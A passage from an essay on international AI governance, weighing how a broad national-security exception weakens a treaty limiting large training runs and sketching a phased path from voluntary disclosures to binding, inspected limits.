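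An exception also makes a treaty less attractive to the same governments that demand one. The United States and China would each like to be free to exceed the limit in an emergency, but neither would like the other to have that freedom. Each has to weigh its own flexibility against being less sure that its rival will stay within the limit. Most governments would probably accept that exchange if the act they feared were a delayed chip delivery, but the exception removes much of the reason for joining if they fear a secret training run that could give the other side a lasting lead.

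Governments could begin with less demanding commitments. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with voluntary disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only after inspectors have tested their methods. A broad security exception would do little harm in the early stages, because a government that used it would only be withholding a notice. Members could agree at the outset that the exception will narrow when the training limits take effect. If they left that change for later, they would need the consent of the governments that had wanted the broad exception.
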